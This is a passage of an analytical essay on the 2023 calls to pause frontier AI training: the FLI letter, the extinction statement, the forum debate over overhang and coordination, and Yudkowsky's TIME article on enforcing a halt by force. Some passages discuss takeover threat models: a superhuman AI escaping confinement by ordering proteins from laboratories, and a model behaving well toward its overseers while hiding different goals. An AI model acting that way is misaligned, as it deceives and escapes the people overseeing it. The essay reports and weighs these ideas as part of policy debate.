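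These numbers are weak evidence of what the staff believed. The counters relied on how people described themselves in a form that had accepted fake entries, and would have missed anyone who left out their employer. The reader who raised the doubt thought some OpenAI employees cared a great deal about catastrophic risk, so they found a single signature stranger than none. They guessed that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had decided not to sign, perhaps together, perhaps on legal advice or instructions from management, but said they had no idea which. Geoffrey Hinton's case makes some kind of pressure plausible. He was at Google in March and did not sign, and it emerged only after he resigned that he had held back from criticizing any company while Google employed him, according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

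Far more laboratory employees signed a 2026 letter asking for the means to slow frontier development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave a total of 1,224, up from about seven in 2023. But the 2026 signers asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown, whereas the DeepMind signers of 2023 had asked their own industry to stop some of its work immediately.

Readers of the April request disagreed about whether the AI companies' silence was suspicious. One noted that competitors who agree to limit production can get into trouble under antitrust law, and said regulators had raided fashion companies that discussed releasing new clothes more slowly to reduce waste. Another suggestion was that the AI companies could share drafts privately and publish together, which would have removed the fear of going first but might have made any antitrust problem worse.

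Another reader preferred that the companies not answer yet, because a chief executive with investors to reassure might publish a poor argument against pausing and then feel bound to defend it. This reader wanted each company to say in advance when its own work would become too dangerous to continue, even if competitors carried on. Five months later, ARC Evals proposed roughly this kind of commitment, called responsible scaling policies.

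The companies said little. Altman complained about the letter, and Anthropic said that debate was helpful and that it did not sign petitions. These remarks did not include the conditions under which either company would pause, which were the main thing requested.

Many people outside the companies stayed silent too. Months later, Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that several people had told him it would be helpful if he said explicitly whether he favored a pause. He preferred a worldwide pause, but he had spent much of that period helping companies adopt responsible scaling policies, which some readers could have taken as opposition to stopping.

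### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May the leaders of all three laboratories did sign a public statement, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

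Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on AI risk. So did many of their senior colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei. If Anthropic had a rule against signing petitions, either it did not apply to the company's leaders as individuals or the company dropped it within two months.

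| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Absent at publication |
| Steve Wozniak | Signed | Absent at publication |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
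| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained that its statement was one sentence long because a longer text could obscure the main message and "people might object to small details". Critics of FLI's letter had raised such objections, arguing about the length of the pause, the burden of proof, the role of governments and the list of lesser risks. Hendrycks left out policy but told Kahn he hoped the statement would lead people to think about policies that could reduce the risk. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety said it had meant to establish a consensus about risks, while FLI had asked for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

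Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to Altman and Amodei, because it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that would limit their companies. He also noted that nobody from Meta had signed. Emily Bender dismissed the statement, as she had the letter, for distracting from harm that companies were already causing.

Both accounts can be true. A chief executive can sincerely fear extinction and also prefer a statement that does not restrict his business, and his signature does not show which mattered more to him. But by the end of May 2023, the heads of the three leading laboratories had publicly said, by signing, that their field might endanger the human species, so they could no longer oppose a pause on the grounds that the danger was imaginary. They would have to argue that a pause was impractical, badly timed or likely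 to make things worse. The safety researchers who refused to sign FLI's letter had already been making largely the same arguments.

Even the agreement on risk was loose. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction might happen, so people who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign. Ranking the problem with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't settle what to do either, since governments respond to those threats with treaties, inspections, research and stockpiles. Bengio and Altman could both accept the sentence while disagreeing about whether OpenAI should be free to train its next model. Vardi had signed the pause letter two months earlier while insisting that "doomsday is not upon us".

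## Whether a temporary pause would reduce the risk

Researchers who agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe disagreed about whether pausing larger training runs for six months would make one less likely. They first argued about it in March and April 2023, mostly on Twitter and in comment threads. In September 2023, Ben West of the nonprofit Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where participants made their cases in full essays.

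### The forum debate of September 2023

The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the debate a month later and sorted the positions into five kinds. He wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, and whether it would help.

| Kind | What would happen | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop large training runs for six months or somewhat longer | Nobody in the debate |
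| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier training stops until a regulator exists that can approve or refuse new models | David Manheim and Thomas Larsen |
| Total stop | Frontier training stops with no end date | Rob Bensinger of MIRI, with Holly Elmore arguing from a similar position |
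| No pause | Development continues at its current rate | Nora Belrose |

In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for a simple pause. Alexander thought its letter was a compromise nobody really supported, and that people had signed it to back one or another of the positions it fell between.

Manheim, a policy researcher, thought an immediate pause was impossible to monitor or enforce. He wanted governments to start by tracking compute, making clear that existing laws applied to AI, and committing themselves to an international regime. He then wanted a moratorium on systems that nobody had shown to be safe. He complained that Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, had attacked a straw man by assuming that a few countries would pause for a while and then lift every restriction.

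Belrose answered that calling a pause a step toward a global agreement did not make the agreement likely. She also opposed a global pause even if it could be made to work. She put the chance that enforcing one would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 percent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent. On those estimates, almost any enforced pause seems likely to add more risk than it removes. A reader who thinks a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten or twenty times more likely than she did could accept much of her reasoning about governments and still want the pause.

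Elmore, who was organizing protests against AI companies, argued that campaigners should take their case to the public. In polls by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, between 50 and 90 percent of respondents had agreed with various statements in favor of going slowly. Quintin Pope was more worried that AI would concentrate power, and he opposed rules that would leave AI to a few supposedly safer companies. Matthew Barnett, whose criticisms of the FLI letter had circulated since March, argued that a pause might never end.

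Most participants posted an essay and did not engage much with the others, but Manheim changed his mind on some points. He came to think that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, and that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and little about values. If he was right about the disagreement, later events can test at least some of the arguments.

### Overhang

1. During a pause, chips keep improving and companies keep buying them.
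2. When the pause ends, developers can put all the extra compute into their next training runs at once.
3. A sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than the same gain spread over several models, because people have no chance to study the models in between.
4. The pause therefore adds more danger when it ends than it removes while it lasts.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. The figures below illustrate how much larger the biggest training run could be at the end of the pause than at the start, based on compounding an assumed yearly growth rate.

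| What grows during the pause | Growth per year | Jump after six months | Jump after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest run, with purchases continuing | 5 times | 2.2 times | 3,100 times |
| The same, with a slower rate | 4 times | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| Only the compute a fixed budget buys | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 5.4 times |
| The same, with a slower rate | 1.32 times | 1.1 times | 4 times |

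Outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4 at roughly 65 times that of GPT-3. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, a 65-fold increase would take a developer about two and a half years, so six months is a small fraction of one step between generations. Five years of unrestricted hardware purchases would allow nearly two such steps at once. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to the six-month pause that FLI asked for, but a serious one to a long pause that doesn't restrict hardware. Zvi Mowshowitz made roughly the same distinction.

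The rates are reasonable but on the high side. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cited an estimate that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which means it grew by a factor of 4 each year. Belrose cited figures showing that the performance per dollar of graphics chips doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.32 each year. Barnett said the price of computing in general halved every two to three years, so a dollar bought 1.26 to 1.41 times as much computing each year. None of these differences changes the comparison between a short pause and a long one.

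A bigger uncertainty is whether companies would keep buying chips for training runs they were not allowed to start. They would still want chips to serve customers, and they could later use those chips for training. But the philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed in July 2026 for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, thought a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment. If compute still accumulated, governments could restrict the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. Ord also doubted that compute would keep growing at its earlier rate without a pause, because some of the growth came from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip production to AI, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

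The table also leaves out better algorithms. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that, in computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. At that rate, research would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 in six months and about 100 in five years. Language models may improve at a different rate, and a ban on large runs might slow the research somewhat. But if the estimate is roughly right, freezing hardware purchases would not prevent a large jump after five years.

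Governments could end a long pause gradually by raising the permitted compute a little at a time. Barnett thought this was possible in theory but very risky, because a war might lead a government to lift the limits overnight. Belrose expected a pause to end rapidly or haphazardly, given how politicians behave.

The claim that a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress has received less scrutiny than the arithmetic. Gan, an economist, modeled a 12-month pause during a period in which AI systems already help to build their successors. The model adds risk for every month that an AI system of a given capability exists, and for each gain in capability from training a stronger one. To isolate the effect of timing, Gan assumed that safety research achieved nothing. A pause at the start of the period still lowered the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent,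 because the developer had more compute when it resumed and so spent less time at the later, more dangerous capability levels.

This result is the opposite of what people who worry about overhang expect, and it follows from Gan's assumption that the danger of training depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Gan acknowledged that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up quickly could make a pause harmful. In the same scenario, a pause that began after about month 13 also raised the risk, because the model in use during the pause was already dangerous by then. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, so these results show how the assumptions interact and do not measure the real risk.

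### Losing a cautious leader's lead

1. In March 2023 OpenAI was ahead of its competitors and took catastrophic risk more seriously than most of them.
2. A careful developer with a lead can slow down later, when its systems become dangerous, without being overtaken.
3. The pause would in practice have stopped only OpenAI, so competitors would have used the six months to catch up.
4. The pause would therefore have used up time that OpenAI might need later.

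Barnett made this argument on Twitter, and several people on LessWrong agreed with him. One noted that Google's chatbot Bard was well behind even the model before GPT-4. Barnett added that a smaller lead would give OpenAI more reason to cut corners on safety.

Mowshowitz did not think a six-month pause would reduce OpenAI's lead much, since most of the company's work could continue. He also doubted that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that mattered in the long run, and he thought a lead that could be erased in six months had little value.

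Later events support him on this last point. No laboratory paused, yet Google and Anthropic had models comparable to GPT-4 within about a year. OpenAI lost most of its lead through ordinary competition rather than saving it for a dangerous moment. A pause might have sped up that loss, but there was much less to protect than the argument assumed.

By 2026 people more often applied the argument to countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considered a leading country that stops while a rival six months behind carries on. In the main scenario the rival needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, the rival has less left to copy and has to rely on its own research.

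On those figures, a leader could stop alone for six months and still be ahead. But the six-month lag and the 12-month figure are both judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the model's other numbers to reproduce them. The outcome also depends heavily on the rival's resources. A rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the leader would lose its lead during a six-month pause. Two American companies with similar access to chips are probably closer to that case.

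A pause by both countries avoids the problem as long as neither cheats. According to Gan, however, cheating becomes easier over time if both keep adding compute. A rival that starts working in secret when the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months. This gives the countries less time to discover a violation and respond, which is another reason to treat a six-month pause differently from one of several years.

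### A shift from scaling to new methods

1. In 2023 the way to dangerous AI depended mostly on new research ideas, and only later would it depend on scaling up known methods.
2. Developers who may not use more compute will look harder for ways to get more capability from the compute they have.
3. A pause on scaling would therefore bring dangerous AI closer by moving effort into research.

This was Steven Byrnes's reason for not signing the FLI letter, though he admitted that many reasonable people in the field disagreed with him about how much depended on new ideas. Ord noted that recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reasoning models, which train by attempting a problem many times, checking the answers and reinforcing whatever worked. This was a change of method, but it required capable models and a great deal of compute. Ord also thought that general AI might need further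 conceptual breakthroughs. The gains since 2023 have not all come from larger runs of the same kind, which somewhat supports Byrnes's view, but scaling has still been important.

It is easier to study whether research can continue under a limit on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past innovations and calculates what fraction of them researchers could still have made under various caps on training compute or hardware. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Stricter caps might slow it somewhat, but even doubling a cap would make little difference to the number of innovations possible under it.

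Byrnes's argument depends on a stronger claim, that a pause would lead developers to do more of this research, and the study doesn't address it. OpenAI and its competitors already had a strong reason to look for more efficient methods in 2023, since compute was their largest expense. A pause would have freed some chips and staff for this work, but the effect over six months would probably have been modest. A longer limit would have a larger effect, as companies reorganized around it. Belrose also expected companies to exploit the wording of a limit, for instance with smaller but more efficient models.

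In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky also worried that campaigning for a pause might instead produce a "partial pause", in which governments temporarily banned large training runs but allowed better algorithms, improvements to finished models and more hardware. He thought some countries might ban the runs while others did not, and that researchers might then move to those without a ban.

### Alignment research needs stronger models

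1. Alignment researchers make progress mainly by trying ideas on real models and correcting what fails.
2. During a pause they could use only models no more powerful than GPT-4.
3. They could already align those models fairly well, so there was little more to learn from them.
4. A pause would therefore hold back alignment research along with everything else.

Belrose supported this argument with the history of the field. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments, and she thought the results ranged from useless to misleading. She noted that MIRI, the leading institute for such work, had admitted failure. Researchers had since learned to turn erratic language models into helpful assistants by training them on human ratings of their answers. She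 expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, in which plausible but false ideas would take hold because nobody could test them.

Her critics mostly disputed the claim that researchers could already align GPT-4. Several commenters, including Byrnes, replied that a model can learn to behave well toward people who have power over it while having quite different goals. On that view, the success of training on human ratings is weak evidence that a more capable system would be safe, and researchers could still learn a lot by studying GPT-4. Another reader pointed out that the failure of MIRI's theoretical work didn't show that the newer experimental work would succeed, since both might fail if the problem was hard enough.

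Researchers have learned much from stronger models since then. Ord gave the example of systems that reason in human language before answering, which lets people read the reasoning and look for signs of trouble. He called this an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage, but said further capability research could destroy it by making the reasoning illegible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2026 that current models had made safety research far more productive than it was a few years earlier. Gan, who reported Amodei's view, added that nobody had measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger.

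An alignment researcher Reed interviewed was more skeptical, and argued that experiments on frontier models could only approximate superintelligence with less capable systems, because the systems people most need to understand don't exist yet. The researcher also thought that alignment researchers inside AI companies were getting diminishing returns, and that theory should complement their experiments.

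Even if Belrose was right about the value of stronger models for safety research, that alone was not enough to reject a short pause. A six-month pause would have delayed each later model by at most about six months. Researchers would have had to wait longer to study those models, but the dangers would also have arrived later by about the same amount. The pause would have harmed safety only if researchers had wasted the interval. Her argument is stronger against a pause of many years, because researchers might then go years without studying the kind of system they were trying to make safe.

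### A pause that cannot end

1. People would agree to end a pause only once someone had shown that the next models were safe.
2. Nobody knows how to show this, because a capable AI might hide its intentions even from close inspection.
3. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the overhang becomes, so ending it looks more and more dangerous.
4. A pause that begins as a temporary measure could therefore become permanent.

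Barnett put the odds at 10 to 50 percent that society would adopt legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date. Some of the temporary halts he cited simply ended, while others led to lasting restrictions. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA, and the 2014 American moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a permanent treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month suspension of some nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out.

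He thought a permanent ban would require something close to a global police state, because training would become cheaper every year until governments had to watch a very large number of people to enforce the ban. He also objected that a ban would delay cures for disease and aging. He was quite uncertain about the benefits and harms of a brief pause, so his argument applies to the FLI letter only if a six-month pause tends to turn into one lasting decades.

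Manheim accepted that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade, but he rejected the idea that governments would keep a policy in place indefinitely after everyone had agreed it was irrelevant. Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly. He argued that treaties on global problems usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply. He also said ordinary people might support a ban on frontier AI, but not one that interfered with their laptops.

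FLI first proposed that a few companies agree to pause. That pause would have been much easier to end than Barnett's examples, because no law would have kept it in force and each company would have had a financial reason to resume. The government moratorium that FLI wanted as a fallback is closer to his examples, but no government imposed one, so his prediction remains untested.

Ord preferred a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas society has to find a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. Barnett feared that requirement. Ord pointed out that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, emphasized the deaths that superintelligence might prevent, noting that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. He listed a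 brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban as one way a pause could backfire. The researcher interviewed by Reed was less worried about the economic cost, because society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if all new training stopped.

### Saving the pause for later

1. Companies and the public will accept only a limited amount of delay.
2. A month of delay is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers then have better systems to study and everyone has clearer evidence.
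3. A pause in 2023 would therefore have spent the delay at the wrong time.

This is the reasoning behind Alexander's "surgical pause", and Barnett had made the same point in March. Paul Christiano thought governments would probably not adopt a strong pause without much clearer evidence of danger, which also suggests a later date. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, writing on their joint blog that month, thought it most important to stop before building a model that could make humans obsolete. But they also favored slowing down immediately, and then slowing down further.

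One LessWrong commenter estimated that a six-month pause would lead to about three months of faster progress afterwards, assuming that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress and that the pause stops only one of them. The world would get six more months with GPT-4 and three fewer with something more capable. On these figures, the pause would be a mistake only if months with the more capable system were at least twice as valuable as months with GPT-4.

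Bostrom built a model in which time for safety work is more valuable later in AI development. He assumed that safety work proceeds at a moderate rate until AI reaches human-level generality, then speeds up sharply because researchers can study the real system. Progress is fastest for weeks or months, then somewhat slower for about a year, after which the returns decline. Under these assumptions, the best policy in a wide range of cases is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years before releasing it widely. In some cases it is even better to speed up development beforehand.

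Bostrom considered only the interests of people who are already alive, which counts against delay because many of them will die while waiting. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept longer delays. Bostrom also assumed the burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed at human-level AI, so his results aren't independent evidence that it would happen.

Gan made different assumptions and usually found that an earlier pause was better. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. The developer takes one 12-month pause, during which it moves compute from capability research to safety research. If early safety knowledge remains useful for later models, the best time to pause is immediately, even if stronger models would make safety research three times as productive. In that case, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 60 percentage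 points. Waiting helps noticeably only when safety research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge loses its value. Pausing after about nine months is then best, and lowers the probability by about three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether safety research on today's models will still apply to later ones. Gan's "early" pause would come long after 2023. GPT-4 was nowhere near automating software engineering, so knowledge gained from it in 2023 would have had to apply to much more advanced models, which supports the view that the letter was premature.

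The case for pausing later assumed that the total amount of delay was fixed and that someone would recognize the right time to use it. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would know when AI was one step from being dangerous. Alexander saw the same difficulty for a surgical pause and noted that its supporters recommended being very conservative about the date. The main argument on the letter's side was that an early pause might make later ones easier, which would increase the total delay possible.

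### Practice in coordination

1. At some point AI developers may need to stop together.
2. The biggest obstacle is that each one doubts the others would keep an agreement.
3. A short pause costs little and would show that such agreements can work.
4. A pause in 2023 would therefore have made a later and more important one more likely to succeed.

Mowshowitz valued the letter almost entirely as practice for later coordination. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that people who want coordination later should begin early, even "too early", because if they wait until it no longer seems too early, it will be too late. He also thought training was the best place to practice because it is slow, expensive and requires specialized equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on top of a finished model.

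The researcher in the interview with Reed thought that agreement among fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be enough to slow frontier AI development substantially.

It is unclear what the laboratories would have learned from a short pause. If they kept an agreement that cost them almost nothing, that would be weak evidence that they would keep one that cost billions of dollars, and in 2023 nobody outside the companies could have checked whether they had complied. A call for a pause might also do damage if everyone ignored it. One LessWrong commenter worried that the letter would establish a norm of ignoring AI safety researchers and finding that nothing bad happened. In 2026, Bostrom listed the same possibility, along with the possibility that a pause comes too early and leaves people less willing to try again.

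The laboratories did not pause, so they got no practice at pausing. But later events have given little support to the fear that an unsuccessful call would discredit later ones. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for the means to slow development, and companies paused some of their own training. This doesn't show that the letter helped, since AI had become far more capable by then, which gave people new reasons to worry.

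### Time for governance

1. Laws, evaluations and safety research develop more slowly than AI.
2. A pause lets them catch up.
3. The next models would then arrive in a better-prepared world.

Supporters of the letter knew that a pause by itself would achieve little. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that most objections amounted to saying that the time must be used well. They wanted to spend it developing evaluations and policy ideas, preparing more ambitious demands, and building a larger coalition. A contributor to the September debate, who did not want an immediate pause, likewise thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to create institutions that would still reduce the risk after it ended.

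Six months is very short for developing the tools to manage a slowdown, as FLI conceded at the time. More than three years later, in July 2026, employees of AI companies were still asking for them. People may have worked on the tools less without the pressure of an actual agreement than they would have during a pause, but this record gives little reason to expect that six months would have been enough.

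Ord's account of the Cold War supports starting work on verification early more than it supports a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see them. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* contrasts this with people who declare an AI agreement impossible to verify after thinking about it for less than a day. Work on verification could take years, but researchers can do much of it while training continues. A pause becomes necessary only if dangerous systems are likely to arrive before they finish.

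### A precedent for stopping

1. Many people believe that nobody can stop a technology as useful as AI.
2. This belief discourages companies and governments from trying.
3. One successful pause, even a brief one, would show that it is false.

A supporter of the letter on the Forum thought a pause would also change what investors and new companies expected. If they took it as a sign of more regulation to come, fewer of them would rush to join the race. That would partly offset the worry that competitors would use the pause to catch up with OpenAI.

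Participants in the September debate argued most over whether such a precedent existed. Gerald Monroe, a frequent commenter, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful and profitable or military technology that governments had effectively banned in the last 150 years. His main example was nuclear weapons. Manheim replied by citing human cloning and the ban on CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals that industry had used widely and had to replace at greater expense. Monroe's comparison convinced Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought, but he still considered it possible.

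Neither of Manheim's examples closely resembles AI. Companies had substitutes for CFCs, and few people stood to become rich or powerful by cloning humans. Ord nevertheless found the cloning case instructive, because restraint did not depend on inspectors in every laboratory. Most researchers came to think that cloning people was wrong and no longer wanted to do it. A six-month pause would hardly have produced such a change on its own, because companies that stopped only for a short break would have had no reason to regard the work as wrong.

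## The TIME article and its passage on enforcement by force

Much of the argument over the six-month pause was about how it would end. In the TIME article of 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a halt with no end date and wrote that states should be prepared to enforce it with airstrikes. Yudkowsky (2026) says in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that TIME gave him one day to write the piece. A few lines about force drew much of the public reaction, though they depend on the reasoning before them.

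### The argument for an indefinite halt

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter discussed AI that competes with people at ordinary tasks, but Yudkowsky thought the institute should have worried about AI that is smarter than people. He didn't think anyone could calculate the dangerous thresholds in advance, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

His central premise was that building a superhuman AI under conditions like those of 2023 would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He argued that developers did not know how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that didn't care would use the matter people are made of for something else. He thought confining it to computers would not help for long, because it could begin building things in the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that produce proteins to order. He accepted that people could in principle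 survive creating such an AI, but said this would take careful preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI, one whose workings people could understand.

Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the models of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years, compared with the six-month pause that the letter proposed.

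Yudkowsky argued that nobody would survive the first serious failure with a superhuman AI, so researchers could not learn from failed attempts as engineers usually do. This made having more time more important, because they would have to succeed on the first attempt, which he called an extraordinary thing to ask of any science.

Yudkowsky turned to governments because he did not expect the laboratories to stop by themselves. He wrote that OpenAI planned to have a future AI solve the alignment problem and that DeepMind had no plan. Many researchers, he said, expected a catastrophe but kept working because they thought others would carry on if they quit. He wanted the rest of humanity to step in and solve this problem for them.

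The main features of his halt follow from these premises:

- It would be worldwide, because a superhuman AI trained in one country could kill people in all the others.
- It would be indefinite, because nobody could say when the safety problem would be solved.
- It would have no exemptions for governments or militaries, partly so that China could see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.
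- A ceiling on training compute would fall over the years as algorithms improved.
- Governments would track every GPU sold and quickly reach agreements to keep training from moving abroad.

Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated an agreement.

The steps fit together well, but Yudkowsky gave little support for the central premise. One LessWrong reader noted that he had left out two standard arguments for it: that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that most goals give a system reason to acquire resources and resist being shut down. Another defended the omission, saying technical terms might have put off TIME's audience. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the details of the protein example did not matter, since it was only one illustration of how people might die. A skeptic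 replied that they mattered a great deal, because the disagreement is partly about whether intelligence alone can make up for a lack of data, money and equipment.

### Who would strike whom

Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wanted allied nuclear countries to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

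The TIME article proposed that states use force after they had agreed on a moratorium. They would strike a large computing facility in a country that had not joined. Construction would be enough to trigger a strike, so the attack could come before anyone had trained a model there. No such agreement existed in March 2023, so the passage did not support attacking any data center then operating.

In the article, Yudkowsky did not say how large a cluster would have to be, which members of the coalition would decide, or how reliable the intelligence would need to be. He also didn't mention any steps before the airstrike. Daniel Eth, who defended the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasonably assumed that governments would try diplomacy first and economic sanctions next. In 2026 Yudkowsky wrote that a strike would follow only if diplomacy failed.

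The word "rogue" also confused some readers. Greg Colbourn, another Forum user, took it to mean a reckless private group or even a terrorist cell. But Yudkowsky had just mentioned a country building a cluster, so he seems to have meant a project that a government ran or tolerated. A user called Jason pointed out that bombing a private group's data center would still be an attack on the territory of the country it was in.

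Yudkowsky clarified the nuclear part on Twitter on 31 March. He meant a risk that the other country would start a nuclear exchange in retaliation for a conventional strike, and he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He gave the example of a large GPU cluster in Russia that the United States, Britain and China believed might kill everyone. He argued that they should be ready to destroy it even if Russia threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. He also wanted them to say so well in advance, because he thought both world wars had started partly because countries were unclear about what would make them fight.

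Yudkowsky described the whole policy as a horrible last resort and did not expect anyone to adopt it. He wrote that he had spent 20 years trying to make sure there were other options.

In the clarification, he explains what he meant by running a nuclear risk, but he doesn't soften his claim that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a nuclear war. That ranking follows from his central premise, assuming some people would survive a nuclear war. A reader who doubts the premise has more reason to reject the ranking than any other part of the passage.

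### What others attributed to him

Mowshowitz found people on Twitter claiming that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear first strikes or immediate airstrikes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic wrote that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes", and another wanted leading figures in the movement to condemn him for advocating "state-sponsored terrorism". Futurism reported that he wanted to shut everything down "by any means necessary", but that phrase was Futurism's own. Yudkowsky had named particular means, which did not include sabotage by private citizens.

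Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is harder to fault. Yudkowsky ranked the two dangers in roughly the order given in the headline, though he did not ask for a nuclear war. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger paraphrased the point as "even a nuclear confrontation would be preferable". Vice also quoted the sentence about airstrikes in full.

Yudkowsky's passage was easier to misread than he believed. He thought readers would take it as proposing the use of nuclear weapons only if somebody had already misled them. But Eth, who was on his side, at first wrote that the military response might "plausibly" include nuclear weapons, and retracted this after Bensinger questioned it. A LessWrong user who reposted the clarifications suspected that some readers there had also reached the wrong conclusion by themselves.

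The most lasting summary of the article has been that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb data centers. In 2026 he complained that he had never used those words and that people who put them in quotation marks were lying. The paraphrase describes the act correctly but leaves out that states would carry it out to enforce a treaty against a country that refused to join. Without that context, a reader could imagine one person attacking a data center in their own country with a truck bomb, which he had not proposed.

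### Lawful force and violence

Many critics said the article called for violence. On 30 March Yudkowsky replied that all law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He said an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit such costs rather than hide them behind vague language. He thought being frank about them would help honest opponents argue that the treaty wasn't worth it.

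He conceded that threatening force is morally close to using it, but he distinguished force that a state uses under law from force that individuals initiate. People who say they oppose violence don't usually mean they oppose having a police force.

Mowshowitz agreed, and listed Alyssa Vance, Richard Ngo and Joe Zimmerman among those who wanted to keep the distinction. If every law counts as violence, it is hard to condemn private violence in particular. He added that governments would threaten to bomb a data center to deter anyone from building it, just as they are willing to shoot bank robbers to deter robberies.

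A LessWrong user from Germany rejected the distinction, writing that a person shot by police is no less dead, and that they had learned from their country's history not to find legality reassuring. They still sympathized with Yudkowsky for speaking bluntly. They thought anyone who wants an effective ban must accept violent enforcement if diplomacy fails. They would not bomb a data center themselves and did not want their government to do it for them, so they had refused to sign any of the letters.

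The analogy with domestic law is weaker than Yudkowsky made it sound in 2023. Police enforce rules on people who live under the government that made them, but a country outside the agreement would never have accepted its rules. Yudkowsky handled this better in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he described lawful force as force that people can predict and avoid. A country that had received a clear warning could avoid a strike by not building the data center, whether or not it had signed the agreement. One reader answered that state force is not the same as predictable force, because governments often make exceptions to their own rules.

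### Extreme action on disputed evidence

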